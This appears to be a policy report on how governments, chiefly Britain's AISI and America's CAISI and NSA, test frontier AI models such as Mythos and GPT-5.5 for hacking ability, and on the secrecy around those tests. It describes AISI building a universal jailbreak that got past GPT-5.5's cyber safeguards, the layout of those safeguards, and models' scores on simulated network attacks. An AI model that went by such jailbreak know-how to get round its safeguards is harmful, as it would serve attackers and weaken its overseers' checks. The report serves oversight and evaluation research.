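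Canada is the clearest case of a national agency with access. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that AI minister Evan Solomon confirmed the government had access to Mythos Preview through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency CSE, later officially confirmed that it was taking part in Project Glasswing.

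Anthropic lets its partners use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software they are responsible for, while AISI, as a tester, tries to measure the most a model could do for an attacker with the safeguards off. A partner learns a lot about its own systems but may learn little about how the model would perform on an unfamiliar network.

Access could also disappear. In June, soon after the expansion, the US government banned Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. The ban lasted until 1 July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

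ENISA's position nonetheless improved over the summer. A Commission spokesperson said on 10 September that the agency now had Anthropic's Mythos 5 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Britain's AISI, whose testers are more experienced, had been refused the slightly newer Mythos 5.1 and was still waiting for it then. The administration seems to have been worried mainly about the first weeks after a model's release, since it let European officials have one that had been out for three months.

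### What the other agencies have done themselves

Official pages from the other countries contain plenty of advice and very little testing.

| Country or body | Agency | Published work | Access to Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI and NCSC | AISI tests models; the NCSC helps with design and advises the public | AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
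| Canada | Cyber Centre, part of CSE | Advice that cites British tests | Mythos Preview, confirmed by the minister |
| Germany | BSI | Public warnings; it will handle cybersecurity in the new AI institute | Had not been able to test Mythos Preview in April; later position unclear |
| Australia | ASD | Led joint guidance on AI | Country reportedly has partners; agency not named |
| New Zealand | NCSC-NZ, part of the GCSB | Advice that cites Anthropic's claims | Country reportedly has partners; agency not named |
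| France | ANSSI | Led joint guidance on AI | Country reportedly has partners; agency not named |
| European Union | ENISA | No test results in the public accounts of its access | Mythos 5, confirmed by the Commission; Mythos Preview reported |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has a powerful model but still relies on others for its public evidence. Its *Frontier artificial intelligence* gives much the same advice as the Five Eyes statement, but adds that operators of power, water and similar services should prepare to work for long periods without an internet connection. For evidence of how well AI handles industrial control systems, the centre cites a British NCSC article, which said that models were much weaker in that area but had begun to make progress.

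That passage appears to describe AISI's tests of models released up to February 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range. Second-hand evidence goes out of date quickly in this field, and an operator who read only the Canadian advice could easily have underestimated the danger.

In a more urgent statement on 24 June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned that defenders who used to have days or weeks to react may now have only hours. The centre said it deals directly with AI companies to follow the models' development, and it plans to assess new abilities that could strengthen Canada's defences. It may therefore be doing more testing than it has published. According to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the organisation also runs foreign cyber operations. These give it other reasons to study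 the models and to keep quiet about what it learns.

Germany is the country most likely to start doing its own testing, because the BSI will handle cybersecurity in Germany's new AI institute. BSI president Claudia Plattner told Politico in April that whether such tools would ever be on the open market was an urgent question with deep implications for European security and sovereignty. Germany is on the Financial Times list, but that doesn't show whether the BSI has had access to the model since then.

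Australia's ASD has led the writing of two documents on AI that other agencies then signed, though neither is about measuring how well a model can hack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* credits the Australian agency and names the British and New Zealand centres as partners. It explains how defenders can use AI to find threats sooner and spend less time on repetitive work. The NSA and CISA joined the other document, on how organisations can adopt AI agents safely, according to the Canadian Centre's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*.

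*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), told organisations that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, and attributed that claim to Anthropic. The attribution was honest, and a small agency without access to the model may have had no other option in the first weeks, but a government was still passing on a company's account of its own product.

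France's ANSSI worked with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and others on *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*. The guidance covers a different problem, the risks organisations run when they rely on AI systems, which attackers can tamper with or exploit.

Five of the six officials who signed the June warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies lead cyber defence bodies inside signals-intelligence agencies: Australia's ASD, Canada's CSE, New Zealand's GCSB, Britain's GCHQ and the American NSA. The sixth is from CISA, which is not part of a signals-intelligence agency. The signatories call their partnership "deep and transparent" and say that their collective security depends on how they share information about cyber threats. Some of them may therefore know the results of classified American or British tests without having run any. If so, they had more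 evidence for their confident tone in June than their published sources suggest, but outsiders can't check.

### Can other countries do without American consent?

A government that can't get an early copy of an American model can still test open-weight models, as well as the public versions of closed models with the safeguards on. AISI's comparison in July put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed models at hacking, so an agency that tested only open-weight models would learn what criminals can run for themselves today but would have little warning of what was coming next.

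Some countries want models of their own. A draft of the Canadian government's AI strategy reportedly proposed an alliance of several countries to build AI capacity. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which runs Canada's .ca web addresses, told BetaKit that Mythos might be more clever marketing than a technological revolution, but he still thought it showed how vulnerable Canada would be without its own AI capacity. AISI's tests soon contradicted his suggestion about marketing by confirming how capable these models were. Washington cut off foreign users within the month, which supported his concern about dependence.

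For defence alone, the dependence is less severe than it looks. If GC3 is right that many models scan code about equally well, a country can find a large share of the flaws in its own code with models it can buy or download. The dependence matters more when a country wants to judge for itself how dangerous the newest models are. Britain comes closest to being able to do so, but it still needs permission to use them.

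### What is known about China's agencies

China doesn't depend on American companies in the same way, because Chinese firms make some of the best open-weight models. Its agencies can study those models before or after release without asking anyone abroad. There is very little reliable public information about whether they do so or what they have found.

The firmest evidence about China concerns a company, 360 Digital Security Group. RUSI's guest commentary on Mythos notes that this Chinese security firm has reported significant progress with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. The claim is the company's own, and it doesn't show what the Chinese state knows or uses. The NCSC judges that China is the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, but that judgement is about the threat China poses, and the NCSC has not published the intelligence behind it.

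## How does a partnership between an agency and an AI company work in practice?

When an AI company agrees to let an agency test a model before release, the company supplies a version of the model, the testers run their tasks and report back, and the company decides what to change. The tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, are a good example because AISI and OpenAI both published accounts of them. OpenAI's account is in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks.

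### The agreement

The US government announced its first agreements of this kind, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memoranda that gave the institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. AISI published results from the first joint British and American tests in November 2024, for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December, for OpenAI's o1.

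Both companies have since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day, and had expanded its existing partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

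The American announcements only outline the terms. NIST mentions access before and after release, joint research, information-sharing and tests in classified settings. It doesn't say how many days before release a company must hand over a model, which version it must supply, who in government may see the results, or what happens if something leaks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company would break its agreement by supplying a model late or not at all. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company can presumably ignore the advice it gets.

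### What the testers receive

OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI each two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which are copies of the model saved at some point in its training. One was representative of the version OpenAI was about to launch, and the other refused fewer requests about hacking. CAISI's experts started with the first and switched to the second when the first refused.

Testers need more than a model checkpoint to test the safeguards, because some safeguards are separate programs that monitor the conversation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a fast program that picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a second model that examines those answers and blocks the dangerous ones. To find out whether a criminal could get past these safeguards, testers need the whole system, set up as it will be for customers.

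It also matters whose computers the model runs on.

| Kind of access | What testers can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own service, with safeguards on | How the model and its safeguards behave for an ordinary customer | The agency's tests, which the company may be able to see |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | How much the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | A more dangerous tool, which could do more harm if it leaked or acted outside its task |
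| A copy on government machines | How the model does on secret tasks, without the company watching | The model's parameters, which a thief could use to run it without any monitoring |

These arrangements can overlap, since a model without safeguards can run on either the company's or the agency's machines. OpenAI doesn't say where the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints ran. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, for which a copy on government machines would be best suited, but NIST didn't say in its announcement whether any company has supplied one.

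A company can also give testers a different version of the model from the one it releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that outside testers assessed the hacking abilities of an "early snapshot" of the model, while most of the other results in the document come from the final version. Testing the early snapshot may have made the model look weaker than it was, since a later version did better on AISI's cyber ranges.

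### How long the testers get

Neither company has said how long the institutes had access to its model. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April. If outside testers got access no earlier than staff did, they had at most six weeks before the announcement, and probably less.

That can be too short. Anthropic acknowledges that one set of outside tests of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained", which limited how many experiments the model could run. Hacking tests could easily have the same problem, because a model may work on a large cyber range for many hours and testers need several runs to get a reliable result.

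On the day CAISI announced its new agreements, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that companies let CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release. A month later, Executive Order 14409 allowed up to 30 days. Either period could be too short for testers to report a problem, wait for the company to fix it and test again. AISI never managed to retest GPT-5.5 after reporting a problem.

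### What the tests of GPT-5.5 found

AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a short task and 100 million on each cyber range. The short-task limit was 20 times the one AISI uses to calculate time horizons, so these results give a better idea of what a well-funded attacker could do. Even so, its performance was still improving at both limits.

GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points respectively, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, but it failed on the industrial range. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks by itself once it was inside.

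CAISI's findings were less dramatic. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and a vulnerability-finding test. But when CAISI's experts worked with the model, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programmers. The two institutes used different tasks and comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Experts may also be able to steer older models to good results, in which case the improvement would show up mainly when the models work alone.

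OpenAI then rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, one level below "Critical". It justifies the rating mostly with its own tests. In the most open-ended one, the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used software with strong protections, including web browsers. It found credible leads but never produced a complete working exploit without help. The system card also includes the institutes' results, but OpenAI made the decision and had seen the model do things the institutes had not tested.

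### Reporting back, and publishing

AISI's most useful finding for OpenAI was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. AISI's experts developed it in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them to try, including in long exchanges where the model used tools.

OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards in response. It then gave AISI a version with a configuration error, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside experts had found in separate tests and that OpenAI had verified. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the company's own account and doesn't establish that AISI's jailbreak had stopped working.

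OpenAI updated its system card for GPT-5.5 on 24 April. The government's AISI published its own report six days later, when the model was already generally available, as Willison (2026) noted.

The two documents also give different numbers. AISI's report lists two completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts by GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, while the system card lists one. The average success rate on expert tasks rose from 66.7% in the system card to 71.4% in AISI's report, which moved GPT-5.5 from second place to first, just ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%. AISI may have done more runs or received a later version of the model. One extra success in ten attempts means little, but the ranking changed within a week, so it is a poor basis for deciding which of the two models is more dangerous.

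Both documents disclosed the jailbreak and AISI's failure to verify the fix. The episode doesn't reflect especially well on OpenAI or AISI, so it is a point in favour of the arrangement that both reported it. CAISI's part is much harder to assess because the system card gives CAISI's cyber results in one paragraph, without scores.

### Did testing change the models?

The best evidence is about safeguards. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke through them. An earlier official statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), credits research and tests by CAISI, in partnership with AISI, with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST was describing its own programme's success, but it relied on what the companies had written about their products.

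There is no public evidence that government testing delayed either GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, or led a company to reduce its model's abilities. Anthropic used outside results, including some from government organisations, in its overall assessment of Mythos Preview's risks. But it says it decided to restrict the model because of its own staff's findings, so it would probably have made the same decision without AISI's tests.

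### What each side gains and fears

A company gets free work from specialists who may notice what its own staff missed. The agency's findings are also more credible than the company's own. For example, AISI's results helped Anthropic answer people who had called the restriction of Mythos Preview a publicity stunt. Ball and Frazier give two more reasons for a company to cooperate. If criminals used a new model in a wave of attacks, the company would not want to explain why it had avoided a government test. Voluntary testing may also persuade politicians that they don't need to make it compulsory.

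Ball and Frazier want CISA to guard what it learns about models as carefully as it guards reports of unpatched flaws, because companies may decide not to cooperate if they fear leaks. A thorough evaluation can require a company to share research secrets as well as the model. Anthropic considered the advances behind Mythos Preview too sensitive to describe in public, but it gave outside reviewers extra details so that they could judge how much AI had contributed to those advances.

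The agencies mainly gain time to prepare defenders. Under Ball and Frazier's proposal, CAISI would warn CISA about a dangerous model, and CISA could draw on an emergency fund to help local governments and companies prepare. CISA's director would first have to find that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently. That could be hard to show for an unreleased model, although Ball and Frazier think a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify.

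Depending on the companies also carries risks for the agencies. A company can supply an early version of the model, leave little time for testing or configure the model incorrectly, and the agency may be unable to fix the problem before launch. If a company sees the test tasks, it could train later models on them, even by accident, which would make those models' scores unreliable. It can also mention a government test in its publicity even if the agency had serious reservations or could not finish its work.

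Both sides have some bargaining power. Ball and Frazier doubt that existing law lets the president force companies to submit their models, so an agency that pushes too hard may lose access. But the US government is also a major customer and can punish a company by refusing to buy from it, as it did to Anthropic in early 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War, which includes the NSA, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept that term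 on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. A 2018 law allowed him to exclude Claude on that basis. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

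Mythos Preview came out a month after that order, and the NSA was soon using it, according to two anonymous sources cited by Mitchell. One of them said that other parts of the department were using it too. The 180 days were for removing products the department already had, so they don't explain why the NSA would adopt a new one. Mitchell concluded that the government's need for cybersecurity seemed to outweigh the feud. It was unclear what the NSA did with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment.

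By June, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

The civilian partnership also survived, and the evidence for that is firmer. Anthropic's renegotiated agreement with CAISI was in place in May, while the department was defending the supply-chain label in court. CAISI tests models but doesn't need to rely on them for military work, so it could stay out of the dispute over contract terms.

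The dispute still made cooperation harder. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that in June technology leaders at government agencies wanted to use Mythos but had no clear direction from the White House on how to get it. A partnership that depends on officials making exceptions can also end when they stop making them. Later in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

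Courts have disagreed about whether the department acted legally, partly because it used two different laws against Anthropic. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and found in August that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a supplier that is open about the restrictions it enforces (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as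 supply chain risk*, 2026).

An agency that tests a model through the company's service has to trust the company not to change the model without warning, because earlier test results may not apply to the changed version. Running a copy on government machines would largely solve this problem, but the company would have to give up control of its most valuable property to a government it might be in a dispute with.

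Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an interest in making this argument, but the concern is reasonable and could extend to testing. A company negotiating with the NSA over how long the agency may keep a model, or what it may do with it, knows that the NSA's parent department can exclude it from military contracts. Nothing public shows that the department has used the supply-risk label to get a model for testing. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview suggests that a company keeps some bargaining power as long as it has a model the government badly wants.

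As of 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would.

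## What does secrecy do to the tests?

A government can keep part of a test from the public by simply not publishing it, or by classifying it so that only people with a security clearance may see it. AISI mostly takes the first approach. It publishes scores and describes its tasks, but generally keeps the tasks themselves private. The American executive order of June 2026 goes further and calls for a classified benchmark.

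### What is worth keeping secret

The reasons for secrecy differ for the tasks, the threshold, the results and the agency's own techniques.

AI companies train their models on text from the internet. If a task and its solution are online, a later model may memorise the answer without anyone cheating, and its score would then no longer measure its hacking skill. A published task can also teach people to attack. The risk is small for a puzzle with an invented flaw, but a task built on a real, unpatched flaw would be close to a set of instructions.

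A secret threshold is harder to game, because a developer that knew the exact score could train a model to land just below it. Foreign governments might also learn from the score what the NSA considers alarming or routine. Describing the threshold in words gives away much less. OpenAI, for example, publishes the criteria for its "Critical" category, and an attacker learns nothing useful from them.

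Detailed results can amount to a list of weak points. If a model found a way into a particular kind of government network, an adversary who read the report would know where to look and which model to use. Results can also reveal what an agency knows, for example if its staff note that they have seen a model's attack before.

The strongest reason to classify the tests is to protect the agency's own techniques. The NSA could build tasks from methods it uses against foreign networks, but publishing those tasks would help the targets defend themselves. Experience with real intrusions is also the main thing the NSA can add to tests that civilians already run, so the most valuable tasks in its benchmark are probably the ones it has the most reason to keep secret.

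Some of the framework's critics accept much of the case for secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, finds it understandable that the White House wants to classify details that could help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding safer information, such as the definition of a "covered model". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also concedes that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

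### What it costs

Most of the people who understand frontier models best can't see classified tests. Few staff at AI companies or universities have security clearances, which the US government normally gives only to American citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. When the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models in June, the ban applied to some of Anthropic's own employees, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. A company could therefore hand over a model for testing and get back a result that the engineers who built it weren't allowed to read.

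A secret threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan. If they knew roughly where the threshold was, they could estimate months ahead whether their next model would cross it, and leave time for a government review before launch. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, but it has to reveal an unreleased product to get an answer. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early for this reason.

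Secrecy makes mistakes in the tests harder to catch. Testers make them often, and outsiders find many of them. AISI disclosed that an error in its Zero Energy range had given the models a head start, so readers could discount the result. When AISI and OpenAI published different counts of GPT-5.5's successes on the same range, anyone could compare the two documents. The NSA's benchmark could contain similar errors, and only a small group of officials could notice them.

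The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no one with the right technical expertise is there to catch errors. This is slightly overstated, since the director has to consult other officials, including the head of CISA, which has its own technical staff. But those officials only advise, and all of them work for the government.

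### The framework that only some companies have read

The framework, a separate document from the benchmark, sets out how a company submits a model, how the government protects it and who gets early access. The White House finished the framework in early August 2026 and had still not published it in November.

The order classifies the benchmark but has no provision on classifying the framework, which Constantin described in August as unclassified but not public. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework on 4 August, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

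Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against concentrated government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the nonprofit describing the framework as part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The nonprofit's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. It adds that the public shouldn't assume the administration is acting in good faith, because it has punished an AI company before.

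In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement that month, but that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

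The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It withheld all 30 records that officials had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
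| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. They identify organisations that were allowed to use a model before its release, and that list would help anyone trying to steal the model. The government also says it compiled the list from confidential customer lists that the companies had supplied. Companies might stop sharing such information if the government published it.

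The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only classified information, yet in August an official spoke of the framework as if it were unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. The exemption for internal advice is also a poor fit for a finished document that officials had discussed with outside companies. According to the letter, there would be "grave damage to national security" if the records became public, but outsiders can't tell from it which of the seven pages could cause that damage. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

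The government was apparently already approving partners for the programme while it was still writing the rules. The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", and the first dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework. The messages don't establish that the NSA's director had formally designated a model, because officials may have used "covered model" loosely.

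People with very different views on AI regulation want the text published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the text to be published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

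Nolan found that companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". The smaller companies also can't plan for the rules, because they haven't seen them, although their largest competitors helped to edit them.

Journalists have had to reconstruct the framework from what people remember of a meeting, and their accounts are ambiguous on important details. Mitchell reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the government's 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own employees, which would be a serious restriction because AI companies use unreleased models in their own research. But it could also mean government employees, which would make it an ordinary security measure. Anyone who could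 read the framework could probably tell which is correct.

Foreign governments are in a similar position. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. When the White House asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was applying the framework or making a separate decision.

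Publication might leave some questions unanswered. The person who described the briefing to Nolan said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, either the definitions are in the classified threshold or officials decide case by case.

### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

The best-known result from a classified test reached the public in a single sentence. On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him this. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release.

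*The Economist* quoted Warner on 14 June, but the quotation spread widely only about a week later, when social media users turned it into claims that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, responded that it would be a mistake to take Warner literally and that he should have added caveats. Joshi, apparently making an informed guess, said the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

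Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together and that Mythos had identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours. That didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. In another account that circulated online, an unnamed official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to this official, Rudd did contrast hours with weeks but was describing a team testing the security of internal networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

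News sites then blended these accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* reported Joshi's guess about other tools as fact. Its headline also named the NSA's systems, although Warner had said only "our" systems, which could mean the whole government's. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* combined Warner's "almost all" with the official's more modest verb and made a claim that neither of them had made, that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems.

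Outsiders can't check any version because they lack basic facts about the test. AISI's report on Zero Energy includes the same kind of facts as a normal part of reporting.

| Question | The test Warner described | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Mythos, version not officially stated | Three named OpenAI models |
| What counted as success? | Breaking in or finding vulnerabilities, depending on who is speaking | Administrative control of the research area |
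| How many attempts? | Not public | 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Where did the model start? | Not public | No login details, but in effect already inside because of an error |
| Did people help? | Not public | No |
| Was anyone defending? | Not public | Automatic protection, but no security team |

Where Mythos started matters most. The US government keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos a way in. Finding flaws from inside a network is much easier than reaching it from outside, so a test that starts inside is weak evidence of what a foreign hacker could do with the same model.

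There is also no baseline for comparison, because nobody has said how long the NSA's own staff would have needed to find the same flaws, or whether an older model would have found them. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Warner's claim about real networks is plausible, because AISI had already found that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a simulated company network by itself. The safest reading is that US agencies tried Mythos on sensitive systems and it found real flaws within hours, which both Warner and the unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press support. The evidence for "almost all" is Senator Warner's memory of a briefing, and the official mentioned only certain vulnerabilities.

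Warner holds one of the positions that Congress relies on to oversee secret programmes, and he apparently got a direct briefing. But he had no document he could publish, so the public heard his claim without caveats or a description of the method. The NSA could have made the claim much clearer, without naming any system, by saying which version of the model it tested, whether people guided the model and whether the model exploited what it found.

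### Letting outsiders check

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that cleared outsiders check the NSA's work, and suggests federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

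Such centres would be well placed to catch technical errors, but their independence from the NSA is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says they exist partly to give objective advice, but also depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. The four candidates work mainly for the Department of War, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that a benchmark was badly designed.

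The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes a possible alternative, a new centre working for the Commerce Department. The centre would be less closely tied to the NSA, but it does not exist yet.

An extra assessor would also use up some of the government's 30 days with a model. The assessor could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance, then reviewing only disputed or borderline results for each model.

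The Federation's other, simpler proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company or a hospital could then see whether it qualified. The government's reason for hiding the names doesn't apply to criteria, because they don't identify anyone. Criteria would also address a problem implied in the October letter. If officials choose partners from the AI companies' customer lists, an organisation that isn't yet a customer may have little chance of early access, however much the public depends on it.

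Under either proposal, the public would learn how dangerous a model is only if the NSA also released unclassified summaries of its results. The British NCSC's published threat assessments already work this way. A useful summary of a test would state the model's version, the number of attempts, what human help the model had, what defences it faced and, in broad bands, the result. The agency would still choose what to leave out, so a summary would be more credible if an assessor with security clearance had confirmed that it matched the classified report.

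AISI's practice is the closest to a working model. It keeps its tasks out of training data while telling readers enough to judge a result, and it has published its own mistakes. But outsiders who can't see the tasks can't repeat the tests, so they still have to trust AISI's account. AISI also has an easier job than the NSA, since flaws in a fictional company's network endanger nobody. The NSA couldn't publish a comparable report on real classified systems, but it could test the same models on simulated networks and publish those results.

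In July, CAISI, an American civilian testing body, and AISI jointly published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns* reports that the administration has since limited what CAISI can publish, because officials worry about exposing sensitive information on frontier models. Catenaa is a minor outlet, and no official document confirms its report. If the report is right, even civilian testing in the United States is becoming more secret.

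## What happens to the weaknesses that AI models find?

When a model finds a real flaw in software that people use, whoever ran the model decides what to do. A company normally tells the software's maintainers so that they can fix it. A signals-intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use. The United States and Britain each make that choice through a procedure called an equities process, and both favour disclosure by default. These procedures date from 2017 and 2018, when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person weeks or months.

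### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to report a flaw without helping attackers. The finder privately gives the maintainers enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maintainers confirm it, write a patch and agree with the finder on a date to publish. On that day they release the patch with a notice urging users to install it. The finder often holds back the technical details for a few more weeks.

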